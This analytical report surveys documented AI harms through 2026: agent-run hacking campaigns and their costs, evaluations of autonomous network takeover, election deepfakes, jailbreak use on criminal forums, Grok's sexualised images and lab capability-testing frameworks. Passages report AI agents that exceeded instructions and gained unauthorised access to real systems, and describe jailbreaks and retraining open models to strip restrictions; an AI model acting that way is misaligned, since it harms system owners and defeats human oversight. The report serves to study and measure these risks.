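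The first press account, Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), put the theft at 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so that number must include companies, dead taxpayers or duplicates. Dataconomy reported that Mexican government bodies contradicted each other about how much the attacker took. Gambit Security, the Israeli company that investigated, expected recovery to take weeks to months, but none of these accounts estimates the breach's cost.

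In July a Check Point executive said that AI was now helping throughout break-ins but was not yet hacking fully autonomously, according to Defense One (2026).

### Claude Mythos Preview

Between the Mexican break-ins and the larger campaigns of the autumn, the most capable models became much better at hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave only about 50 organisations access. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, which Check Point Research quotes, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, compared with two from the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It also used roughly $20,000 of computing to find a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

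*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly calls the model a step up, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. It solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

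That simulation has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, according to AppSec Adventures' summary, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Opus 4.6 never took over the network, but the six-step gain was enough for Mythos Preview to do so sometimes. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had finished before, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

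These results fit the argument that small improvements can matter a lot past a threshold. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that got each step right about 96.3 per cent of the time would succeed in three attempts out of ten, and one that got each step right about 98.4 per cent of the time would succeed in six. Each version had only ten attempts, though, so some of the difference could be luck.

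The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the tests don't show whether the model could take over a well-protected network. The institute did get better results when it paid for more computing. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) reports the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders would have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them.

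Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the hackers the company caught had all used Claude models less capable than Mythos. The attacks in that period are therefore weak evidence of what criminals could do with a model as capable as Mythos.

### A hundred companies for $5,000

As late as March 2026, Microsoft had not seen attackers use agents on a large scale, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*. By September, Anthropic was reporting that the use of agents had spread from state-sponsored spies to criminals and political activists. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Russian spying operation took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North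 African government body. A lone French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical of misuse.

Agents also failed, sometimes where older methods worked. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a hacker whose autonomous attacks could not get past login checks. The same hacker stole data through manual attacks that used conventional methods.

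The best evidence on cost comes from a campaign that began on 25 September 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could watch it because the hacker had accidentally exposed the controls on the internet. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, reports that the Chinese-speaking hacker gave the AI agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and had breached more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, the engine maker Cummins and the appliance company SharkNinja. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the hacker had used about $5,000 worth of AI, or roughly $50 per breach.

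That is about $4 per attempt, with one attempt in 12 succeeding. The agents took about three weeks. A person who also needed 23 hours for each success would have spent 2,300 hours on 100 of them, more than a year of full-time work, even without counting the 1,100 failures.

The $50 covers only the cost of getting in, not the hacker's time or the work of turning access into money. Some of the breaches may also have been worth little. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents had taken. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information, and Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier. The harm is clearer in another campaign that Gambit documented in September, in which a hacker used agents to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 payment card records.

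India's government computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned in November that AI-assisted attacks had led to unauthorised payments at financial companies and the technology firms that serve them. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that agents had cut the time between break-in and final damage from days to a few hours. Another Indian agency described transactions of tens of millions of rupees, but CERT-In did not disclose the total.

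Microsoft described an even faster break-in at an unnamed internet provider in early December 2026. About seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, the attacker was searching subscriber records that included names, addresses and phone numbers. The attacker compromised three more servers within 13 minutes and repeatedly changed approach when something failed. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) quotes Microsoft as calling the techniques "largely familiar". Microsoft linked the attack to an AI platform for security testing, but could not tell which actions the AI had taken and which the operator had. The attack may therefore not be one that an agent mostly ran itself.

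In a few cases, nobody had ordered an attack. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) links to the company's July disclosure that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. CERT-In also reported that agents under research and evaluation had exceeded their instructions and got into Indian systems. The sceptics' arguments about criminals as small businesses do not apply to these incidents, since an agent that isn't trying to make money doesn't need people to move stolen funds.

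### Miessler's record of incidents

Daniel Miessler, who writes about security, has tried to measure how common such attacks are by keeping a public record of them, which he introduced in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026). By 17 November 2026, the record, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 reported attacks since the start of 2023 in which the attackers had used AI or credible evidence suggested they had.

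| Year | Reported cases | Cases in which AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 | 45% |

AI did attack work in 92 of the cases on the list. It ran on its own in 25 of them, and Miessler classes the other 67 as semi-autonomous. In the remaining 197 cases, AI only assisted a person.

He also grades the evidence that the attackers used AI:

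- **Confirmed** (146 cases) means that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says so and has direct evidence, such as the provider's logs or the attacker's recovered instructions.
- **Strong** (110 cases) means that a credible security firm or agency has inferred it from traces, such as code that looks machine-written.
- **Suspected** (33 cases) means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin or second-hand, or comes from the attacker's own boasts.

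The "confirmed" grade covers only whether the attacker used AI, not how serious the attack was. The record also includes failed attempts and deepfake fraud, such as the Arup video call, and it counts each operation once, no matter how many companies it reached, if any. The 177 cases in 2026 therefore can't be compared directly with the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in Verizon's latest annual study, but agent-run attacks are probably still a small part of all hacking.

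Published reports also depend on how attacks are discovered. Check Point Research found that every operation in its spring review was exposed by the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, and none by the victim's defences. Careful attackers who run a model on their own computers could easily be missing from the record. But agent attacks make better news than chatbot-written emails, so they may be over-represented among reported cases.

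Changes in reporting alone could explain the rise from 16 to 45 per cent only if agent-run attacks had become about four times as likely to be reported, relative to attacks in which AI only assisted. Reporting has probably shifted somewhat in that direction, since a criminal asking a chatbot for help is no longer news. But the detailed evidence from individual cases makes it hard to believe that reporting explains the whole rise.

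### Old weaknesses, less labour

Many security researchers think agents have changed the speed of hacking more than its methods. Within days of Anthropic's first disclosure, Rebholz (2025) argued in *The Turning Point* that AI was increasing the pace and scale of attacks, not inventing new techniques. Anthropic found that the spies had relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools. According to Cyberwarzone, weak passwords and exposed systems were enough for the attackers in a campaign that Amazon disclosed in February 2026. *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) likewise concludes that AI helped with scale, while old systems and weak security remained key.

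On this reading, low-tech methods still lead, because an agent that guesses a weak password is using a low-tech method. If so, familiar defences such as fixing known flaws and protecting logins would stop many of these attacks.

There are exceptions. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose agents searched for flaws around the clock. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the group confirmed them in its own laboratory. The French-speaking activist used an undocumented flaw to get into at least four websites. Fagerland was also impressed by some of the September campaign. After finding no weakness in a company's main application, agents located a related system and spent hours working out how to get into it.

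People who see agents as a real break with the past emphasise the labour they save attackers more than the novelty of the attacks. Anthropic says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois as saying that the low cost of agents "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation".

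However, the scale of these attacks is not new, because conventional software can already attack huge numbers of websites that share a known flaw. One such operation, which Check Point Research calls Bissa Scanner, scanned millions of addresses and compromised more than 900, about nine times as many victims as the September campaign had when Reuters reported on it. Its operator used AI to maintain the software and sort the results, but not to carry out the break-ins.

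Unlike scanners, which try the same thing everywhere, agents can treat each target differently. The September agents could spend a day looking for whatever weakness a particular company had. This used to be skilled human work, like the spear phishing that Herley calls "non-scalable". The cost still rises with the number of targets, but at $4 an attempt it hardly limits attackers.

Each break-in may be low-tech even though the campaign is not. A person without AI could have broken into any one of the hundred companies, but could not have worked on 1,200 targets individually in three weeks. The September campaign fits Brundage and colleagues' forecast of cheaper, more widespread versions of familiar attacks well. The sceptics' description is more useful to a company deciding what to repair, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the forecast.

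### Known losses

Agents have not yet overtaken conventional hackers in recorded financial damage.

| Attack | Who did most of the hacking | Known financial cost |
|---|---|---|
| MGM Resorts, 2023 | People | About $100 million |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | People | About $3.1 billion |
| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | People | About £300 million |
| Spying campaign, 2025 | AI agent | No figure |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | AI agent, closely directed | No figure |
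| Website campaign, 2026 | AI agents | No figure for victims |
| Indian financial firms, 2026 | Unclear | Several crore rupees or more, total undisclosed |
| Internet provider, 2026 | Unclear | No figure |

Ransoms show a similar gap. Surnow lists payments of $4.4 million by Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and $15 million by the casino company Caesars in 2023, before agents could do this kind of work. In one case in Anthropic's September report, a Russian-speaking criminal sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for stolen data, but the report doesn't mention anyone paying. In October, attackers used an autonomous agent against the programming platform OpenCode, got into the accounts of 1.4 per cent of its users and spent their money. Forlini reports that some people lost as much as $1,700.

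The table compares some of the most expensive conventional attacks on record with agent attacks that were mostly less than a year old, and companies can take many months to work out what a breach has cost them. It also assigns no monetary value to stolen tax records or government secrets, whose loss may be the main harm in the Mexican and spying cases. Still, a large company can hardly hide weeks of closed pharmacies or empty shelves. The known agent attacks include nothing like that, which is fair evidence that agent attacks had not caused comparable disruption by early December 2026. The evidence is not conclusive, because a ransomware victim may never learn that an agent did the hacking.

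The price of AI is probably not what limits these losses. At $50 per break-in, a gang could break into 100 companies for $5,000. If just one paid $139,875, the median ransom in Verizon's study, the gang would get back 28 times what it had spent on AI. It would still have to work out which companies had anything worth a ransom, negotiate with them and collect the money. The attackers in India avoided negotiating by sending the money through their victims' own payment systems, but they would still have needed accounts to receive it.

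## What safeguards prevented and what warnings overlooked

People who warned of political deepfakes and AI-run break-ins can say that harm has been limited so far because their warnings led companies and governments to take precautions.

The argument that safeguards prevented the predicted harm is easiest to examine for the 2024 elections, because the main precautions are on record. It is hard to refute outright, since the harm would be absent whether the safeguards worked or the forecast was wrong. But if safeguards did prevent harm, more of it should have appeared where they were missing.

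### The precautions of 2024

OpenAI's image generator refused to depict real people, including candidates. OpenAI (2024) estimates that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, their running mates and President Biden in the month before the US election. The company also banned chatbots that posed as candidates, and ChatGPT directed people to an official website on how to vote in about a million answers that month.

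OpenAI's count of 250,000 refused image requests overstates the number of attempts at deception. Someone who reworded a refused request five times could account for six of them, and many people probably wanted a joke. If one in 1,000 of the refused images would have gone viral as a deception, OpenAI prevented 250 viral fakes, about nine times the 27 that the Alan Turing Institute counted in that year's British, French and European elections. If the share was one in 100,000, it prevented two or three. The count doesn't indicate which share is closer to the truth, and anyone OpenAI refused could try another company's generator.

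At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, technology companies launched a broader promise, the AI Elections Accord, to help stop deceptive AI content from interfering with elections. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined how the 27 signatories reported on their eight commitments, which included labelling AI content and testing models for election risks. Although 85 per cent gave some information to a US senator who asked, fewer than half reported on the accord's website or answered the Brennan Center. X told the senator that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific measures. Outsiders could not check these claims, so the accord is weak evidence that the companies prevented anything.

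The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), acted soon after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. In February 2024 it ruled that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024) reports that the ruling also gave state attorneys general more power to pursue voice-cloning scams. In September the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the call, $6 million.

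The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) imposed that fine under the Truth in Caller ID Act, a law against disguising the number a call comes from, so the penalty did not depend on AI. Kramer could have faced the same fine if he had hired a human impersonator. When the FCC first proposed the fine, it had not concluded that the calls broke its robocall rules, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) pointed out. The ruling on AI voices may have deterred others before November, but the best-known punishment for an election deepfake was for disguising a phone number, a low-tech part of the scheme.

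### Where safeguards were missing

By the end of 2024, 20 US states had laws against deceptive AI in election material, 15 of which had passed them that year. Most of the laws require a label and set civil penalties. *Concerns About AI Election Impacts Are Overblown (So Far)*, a Governing column by Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found no documented case of a state enforcing such a law. In Indiana, Mike Braun's campaign for governor aired an advert in which his opponent's supporters appeared to hold signs against gas stoves. The signs were fake and the advert lacked the required label. The campaign added a label, kept running the advert and was not penalised.

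McIsaac also saw no clear evidence that unlabelled deepfakes were rarer in states with laws. His observation is a weak test of the laws, because he gives no state-by-state count and opposes further limits on political speech. Even a proper count might not settle the question. Fakes about presidential candidates cross state lines and state courts cannot reach foreign forgers, which leaves only local fakes to compare, and these were few. If 30 local fakes would have appeared without any laws, spread evenly over the 50 states, 12 would have been in the 20 states with laws. Preventing a quarter of those would leave nine, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of three.

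Open models are a better test of whether refusals mattered, because no company can refuse their users' requests. Downloadable image generators had been available since 2022, so a forger whom ChatGPT turned away in 2024 could have used one of those instead. The predicted flood of political deepfakes still did not arrive. This counts against the idea that refusals were the main reason, although the extra effort of setting up an open model may have put off casual forgers. Tracing the fakes of 2024 to the models that made them would give a clearer answer, but little public evidence of that kind exists.

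By early 2024, Kapoor and Bommasani's team had found that people were using open models to make sexual images. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which groups that share images of child sexual abuse retrained open models, partly to get round built-in restrictions. The lack of company safeguards thus led to harm where demand was high. This fits the sceptics' explanation for elections, that there was little unmet demand for political falsehoods.

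The timing also raises doubts about how much the safeguards prevented. The 2020 US election had few deepfakes too, and it came before the accord, the FCC's ruling and most of the state laws. Those precautions can't explain why deepfakes were rare in 2020, though the tools were also much worse then.

An image generator's refusal to make a deepfake may not have prevented the deception, because the forger could easily put a false caption on a real picture instead. In 2024, the News Literacy Project found this trick far more often than the use of AI.

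Warnings could also have worked by influencing people instead of software. McIsaac argues that years of publicity had made voters sceptical, and that officials and reporters were ready to respond. When a video in late October 2024 seemed to show an election worker destroying ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, the county and local police quickly exposed it as fake. Comparing models could not detect this effect, because the publicity reached the whole country at once.

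### What criminals ran into

There is more direct evidence that safeguards hindered criminals. In the forum posts that Hughes and colleagues studied, criminals had some early success with jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. From late 2024 they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many said that the Chinese model DeepSeek was less restricted than American ones. Others moved to open models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer can't update the copy on a user's computer. But those models were slower, needed expensive equipment and gave worse results. By mid-2026 shared jailbreaks had become more elaborate, which suggests that simple ones no longer worked.

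Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards help even when people can bypass them fairly easily. A criminal who has to find a new jailbreak every week can still get an answer, but will struggle to build a large automated business that way. The researchers are otherwise scathing about the AI industry's claims, which makes their conclusion more credible than if a company had said the same about its own product.

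Safeguards may not have prevented much crime. The same study found that beginners got little out of AI and preferred ready-made scripts, so blocking their use of AI may have made little difference. But AI may have added little because safeguards blocked the most useful requests. Comparing two equally capable models, one with safeguards and one without, would help separate these explanations. Criminals on the forums couldn't make that comparison because the models without safeguards were also weaker. Their disappointment with open models could reflect poor quality as easily as a lack of criminal uses for AI.

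The forums also carried advertisements for fake nude images. In 2023 one seller, who claimed to have built an AI tool with three partners, offered to make "any girl nude" for $1 a picture, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such prices to measure safeguards, because customers have less reason to pay for images that an ordinary chatbot will make for free. In late 2025, an ordinary chatbot did make such images for free.

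### Grok and sexual images made without consent

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of women and children to remove their clothes or put them in sexual poses. A short written request was enough, and Grok posted the result in public. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

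Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Times used AI models to sort them and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample. The research group AI Forensics did the third study, according to Computer Weekly.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
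| CCDH | 20,000 images, 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 25 December–1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |

The Times' share comes to about 1.8 million images of women, and CCDH's to just over three million images of women, men and children. CCDH's figure is higher partly because its definition includes people in swimwear. Both methods classified what the images showed, so they can't establish how many of the people had agreed to be in them. They also don't measure the number of victims, since one person could appear in hundreds of images. Conger and colleagues found that the women included actresses, musicians and influencers, as well as ordinary users of the site.

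CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the true total could plausibly be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Even at the low end, Grok would have posted more than 1,700 such images a day.

Earlier tools had worked on a much smaller scale. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The Times estimated that Grok produced 1.8 million images in nine days, or about 43,000 every five hours, though a still picture takes far less work than a video. At the forum seller's bulk price, 1.8 million pictures would have cost about $1.5 million. Few of Grok's users would probably have paid the seller's price or gone looking for a criminal forum.

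The episode is some of the best evidence that safeguards matter. On 8 January X limited image creation to people who paid for premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. Some of the fall could be due to lost interest, but a restriction that shut out most users must have had some effect. The earlier surge is harder to interpret, because it began just as Musk's posts gave Grok's image editing enormous publicity.

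The later restrictions had gaps. X announced in mid-January that nobody could use Grok's public account to put real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images when users stated that the people in them had not consented.

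Specialists had described this harm years earlier, as Citron did when she told Congress about Rana Ayyub. Better detection, one of the main remedies proposed for political deepfakes, would have done little to help victims, because a picture can humiliate a woman even when everyone knows it is fake.

Much of the effort in 2024 went into protecting elections, as the accord, the FCC's ruling and the 20 state laws show, but X would probably have neglected other safeguards anyway. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines three of the annual reports in which X must assess the risks of its service under European Union law. None of them mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. In her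 account, X and xAI left out safeguards for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

Regulators responded slowly. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and was still deciding in October whether the company had broken the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* states that the regulator will next issue provisional findings if the evidence supports them, and that X can then respond.

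The European Union banned "nudifier" systems, which make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the members' proposal to exempt systems with effective safety measures. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final ban covers both systems designed to make such images and systems that foreseeably produce them because they lack reasonable and effective safeguards. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore fall under the ban if its developer fails to block such images. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the new ban, since regulators could have enforced existing rules.

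Hughes and colleagues set out to study hacking, but they call harassment with these tools a more urgent concern than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. They recommend regulating large platforms' business models as well as improving safeguards, because determined abusers will still retrain open models.

### The costs of alarm

Publicity about deepfakes may have protected voters by making them suspicious of pictures, including real ones. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024), summarising a Financial Times report, cites an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study in which social media users mistook real images for AI more often than the reverse. This may be partly because there were so few AI images. If 95 of every 100 pictures are real and people misjudge one in ten of either kind, they will wrongly doubt about 19 real pictures for each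 fake they believe. Those mistakes still matter because they give politicians a chance to deny something true.

Chesney and Citron's "liar's dividend" depends on such denials working. *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments that tested this on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians involved. Some responses falsely called the story misinformation, and either suggested that nobody could know what was true or urged supporters to rally against opponents. Both kinds raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did.

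The denials worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. Chesney and Citron had feared nearly the opposite, that people would stop trusting recordings. Politicians could deny a newspaper story long before deepfakes existed, so the experiments suggest that AI had added little to the liar's dividend when the researchers ran them. Convincing AI video was not yet easy to make, however, and the advantage of video may have shrunk since. The false claims did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

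Simon and Altay think alarm about AI does wider harm. They see it as part of a recurring cycle of panics about new technology, and argue that it may draw attention away from older threats to elections, such as keeping eligible people from voting, intimidating election officials and attacking journalists. It may also lead to poorly chosen policies. The state laws are a plausible example, since they regulate local campaigns, which were slow to use AI, and can't be enforced against foreign forgers. However, a legislature can pass a labelling law and also protect election officials, so showing that alarm displaced better policies would take evidence of what lawmakers dropped.

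Another concern is that exaggerated warnings could lower trust in elections and satisfaction with democracy. Officials sometimes made strong claims on little evidence. When the FCC proposed fining Steve Kramer, Commissioner Gomez (2024) wrote in *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* that Kramer had "compromised trust in democracy itself", although his calls made little apparent difference to the vote.

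McIsaac reports that the share of American voters who thought the election was well run rose from 59 per cent in 2020 to 88 per cent in 2024, after a year of warnings about deepfakes. Simon and Altay had feared that such warnings could reduce trust. The rise does not rule this out, because most of it came from Republicans, whose candidate had won, and an increase that large could easily hide a smaller loss caused by the warnings.

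## Which dangerous capabilities to test first

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialist staff, computing power and sometimes weeks of laboratory work, so AI companies must choose which abilities to test for. If they ranked abilities by the harm people have already suffered, fraud would come near the top. They have mostly not ranked them this way, and the history of one ability, persuasion, helps explain why. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Google started tracking it five months later.

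### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. A forum post, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, lists the framework's four areas as hacking, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach the highest risk level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, so a persuasion test could in principle have blocked a release.

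The second version, dated 15 April 2025, dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle it in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating influence operations. The framework itself adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not say which criteria they failed. In OpenAI's own words, its five criteria require a risk to be "plausible", "measurable", "severe", "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Here is how persuasion might fare on each:

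| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion might fare |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by the most advanced AI | Possible to describe, for instance forged evidence that starts a war |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Experiments measure changes of opinion, which are a long way from deaths or damage |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No known political deepfake has come close |
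| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve with existing tools, such as those of 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" | Mass propaganda is old, but a long personal conversation with every voter would be new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Changes of opinion fade, but an election result is hard to undo |

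Even a familiar attack can count as "net new" if AI makes it much cheaper or puts it within reach of new attackers, as agents did with break-ins at about $50 each. The severity criterion probably excludes more capabilities, and it is the simplest explanation for dropping persuasion.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but does not think this excuses OpenAI from tracking persuasion. He worries that persuasion by future models may not stay ordinary and reversible. If a system could convince almost anyone of almost anything, it might also talk people out of correcting the damage.

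Mowshowitz also cites advice from OpenAI's model o3 to restore persuasion, at least as a "research category". This category covers abilities that don't meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It includes nuclear weapons, partly because OpenAI can't fully study them without classified information. Difficulty of measurement therefore can't explain why OpenAI left persuasion out of both groups.

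The experiments on political persuasion give little evidence that models are near the level Mowshowitz fears, where they could convince almost anyone. The average shift was 9 points on a 100-point scale, and much larger models did only slightly better. These results are a good reason to test for extreme persuasion rarely, but a weaker reason to stop, since an occasional test would show whether models had become much more persuasive.

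In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. The category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. The version dated 17 April 2026, the latest available in July 2026, still calls the threshold "exploratory". The threshold counts only the harm a model would add to what people could do without generative AI. Google argues against very costly precautions against theft of such a model, because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself.

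This resembles OpenAI's point about society-wide solutions. The two companies seem to disagree more about whether to keep testing for persuasion, which they don't expect to be catastrophic soon, than about how dangerous it is today.

Google's tests use human volunteers, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. In the method Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison group without AI. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again and observe what people do. They assess how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

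Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, twice as many as to hacking. But its tests of how well safeguards resist bypass attempts cover only hacking and weapons. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) says Google initially withheld Argon from the public over safety concerns, but the structure of Google's report suggests that manipulation was not the main concern.

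Manipulation also returned to OpenAI's published rules in May 2026. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements, and the document lists manipulation alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control. However, OpenAI set no risk levels for manipulation and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release. OpenAI probably brought manipulation back more because of the legal requirements than because it changed its mind.

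That document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The attack on Change Healthcare cost about $3.1 billion. If a model had materially contributed to such an attack, the harm could have passed this bar but fallen far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework.

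All these rules are still changing. Five versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect between February and July 2026, and the last of them, version 3.4, was still current in early December (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI announced a revision of its April 2025 framework in August, but was still using the April 2025 version when it assessed its model Astra in September. On 28 September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices.

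### Why the largest harm need not come first

A capability test is useful only if its result might change what somebody does. Grok posted millions of sexualised images in early 2026, but nobody needed a test to know that an image editor without adequate restrictions would make them. Grok's developer could have prevented much of the harm by blocking the requests.

A rough rule captures this:

value of a test = harm AI would add × chance that the result changes a decision × share of that harm the decision prevents

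Past harm affects only the first factor, and only as far as it helps predict the harm AI would add. Losses from frauds that would have happened anyway don't count. The other two factors depend on what the company already knows and on what attackers could do if it withheld the model.

The following figures are invented, and show the value of a test for one year:

| Ability | Harm AI would add | Chance of changing a decision | Share prevented | Value of the test |
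|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing scam messages | $5 billion | 1% | 2% | $1 million |
| Autonomous hacking | $5 billion | 20% | 20% | $200 million |
| Helping to make biological weapons | $10 million to $10 billion | 20% | 50% | $1 million to $1 billion |

Scam messages and hacking add the same harm in this example, but the hacking test is worth 200 times as much. The scam test would be a poor investment at $2 million, even though the harm is in the billions.

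The rule leaves out the harm from a wrong test result, which could keep a harmless model from hospitals that would have used it to find flaws in their software. It can also count the availability of other models twice. If the first factor measures only what a new model would add to those already available, the possibility that criminals could switch to those models should not also lower the third factor.

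### Scam messages

Weak models already write good scam messages, and sometimes a template is enough. A developer would therefore learn almost nothing from testing whether a new model can write such messages. If the developer withheld the model, scammers could keep using an older one.

Monitoring is more useful here, because a scam is easier to recognise from a pattern of use than from a single message. One polite translation looks innocent, but the company can spot and ban an account used to translate hundreds of romantic messages, invent personas and forge legal notices.

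A different fraud test might be worth running, one that checks whether a model can carry on hundreds of conversations at once, from the first text to the request for money, for less than a gang spends on forced labour. The answer is less obvious, and it could affect how many conversations a company lets one customer automate. "Fraud" is therefore too broad a category for deciding what to test.

### Autonomous hacking

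Hacking tests have already changed decisions. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking. OpenAI then began monitoring every use of Astra that involved software tools.

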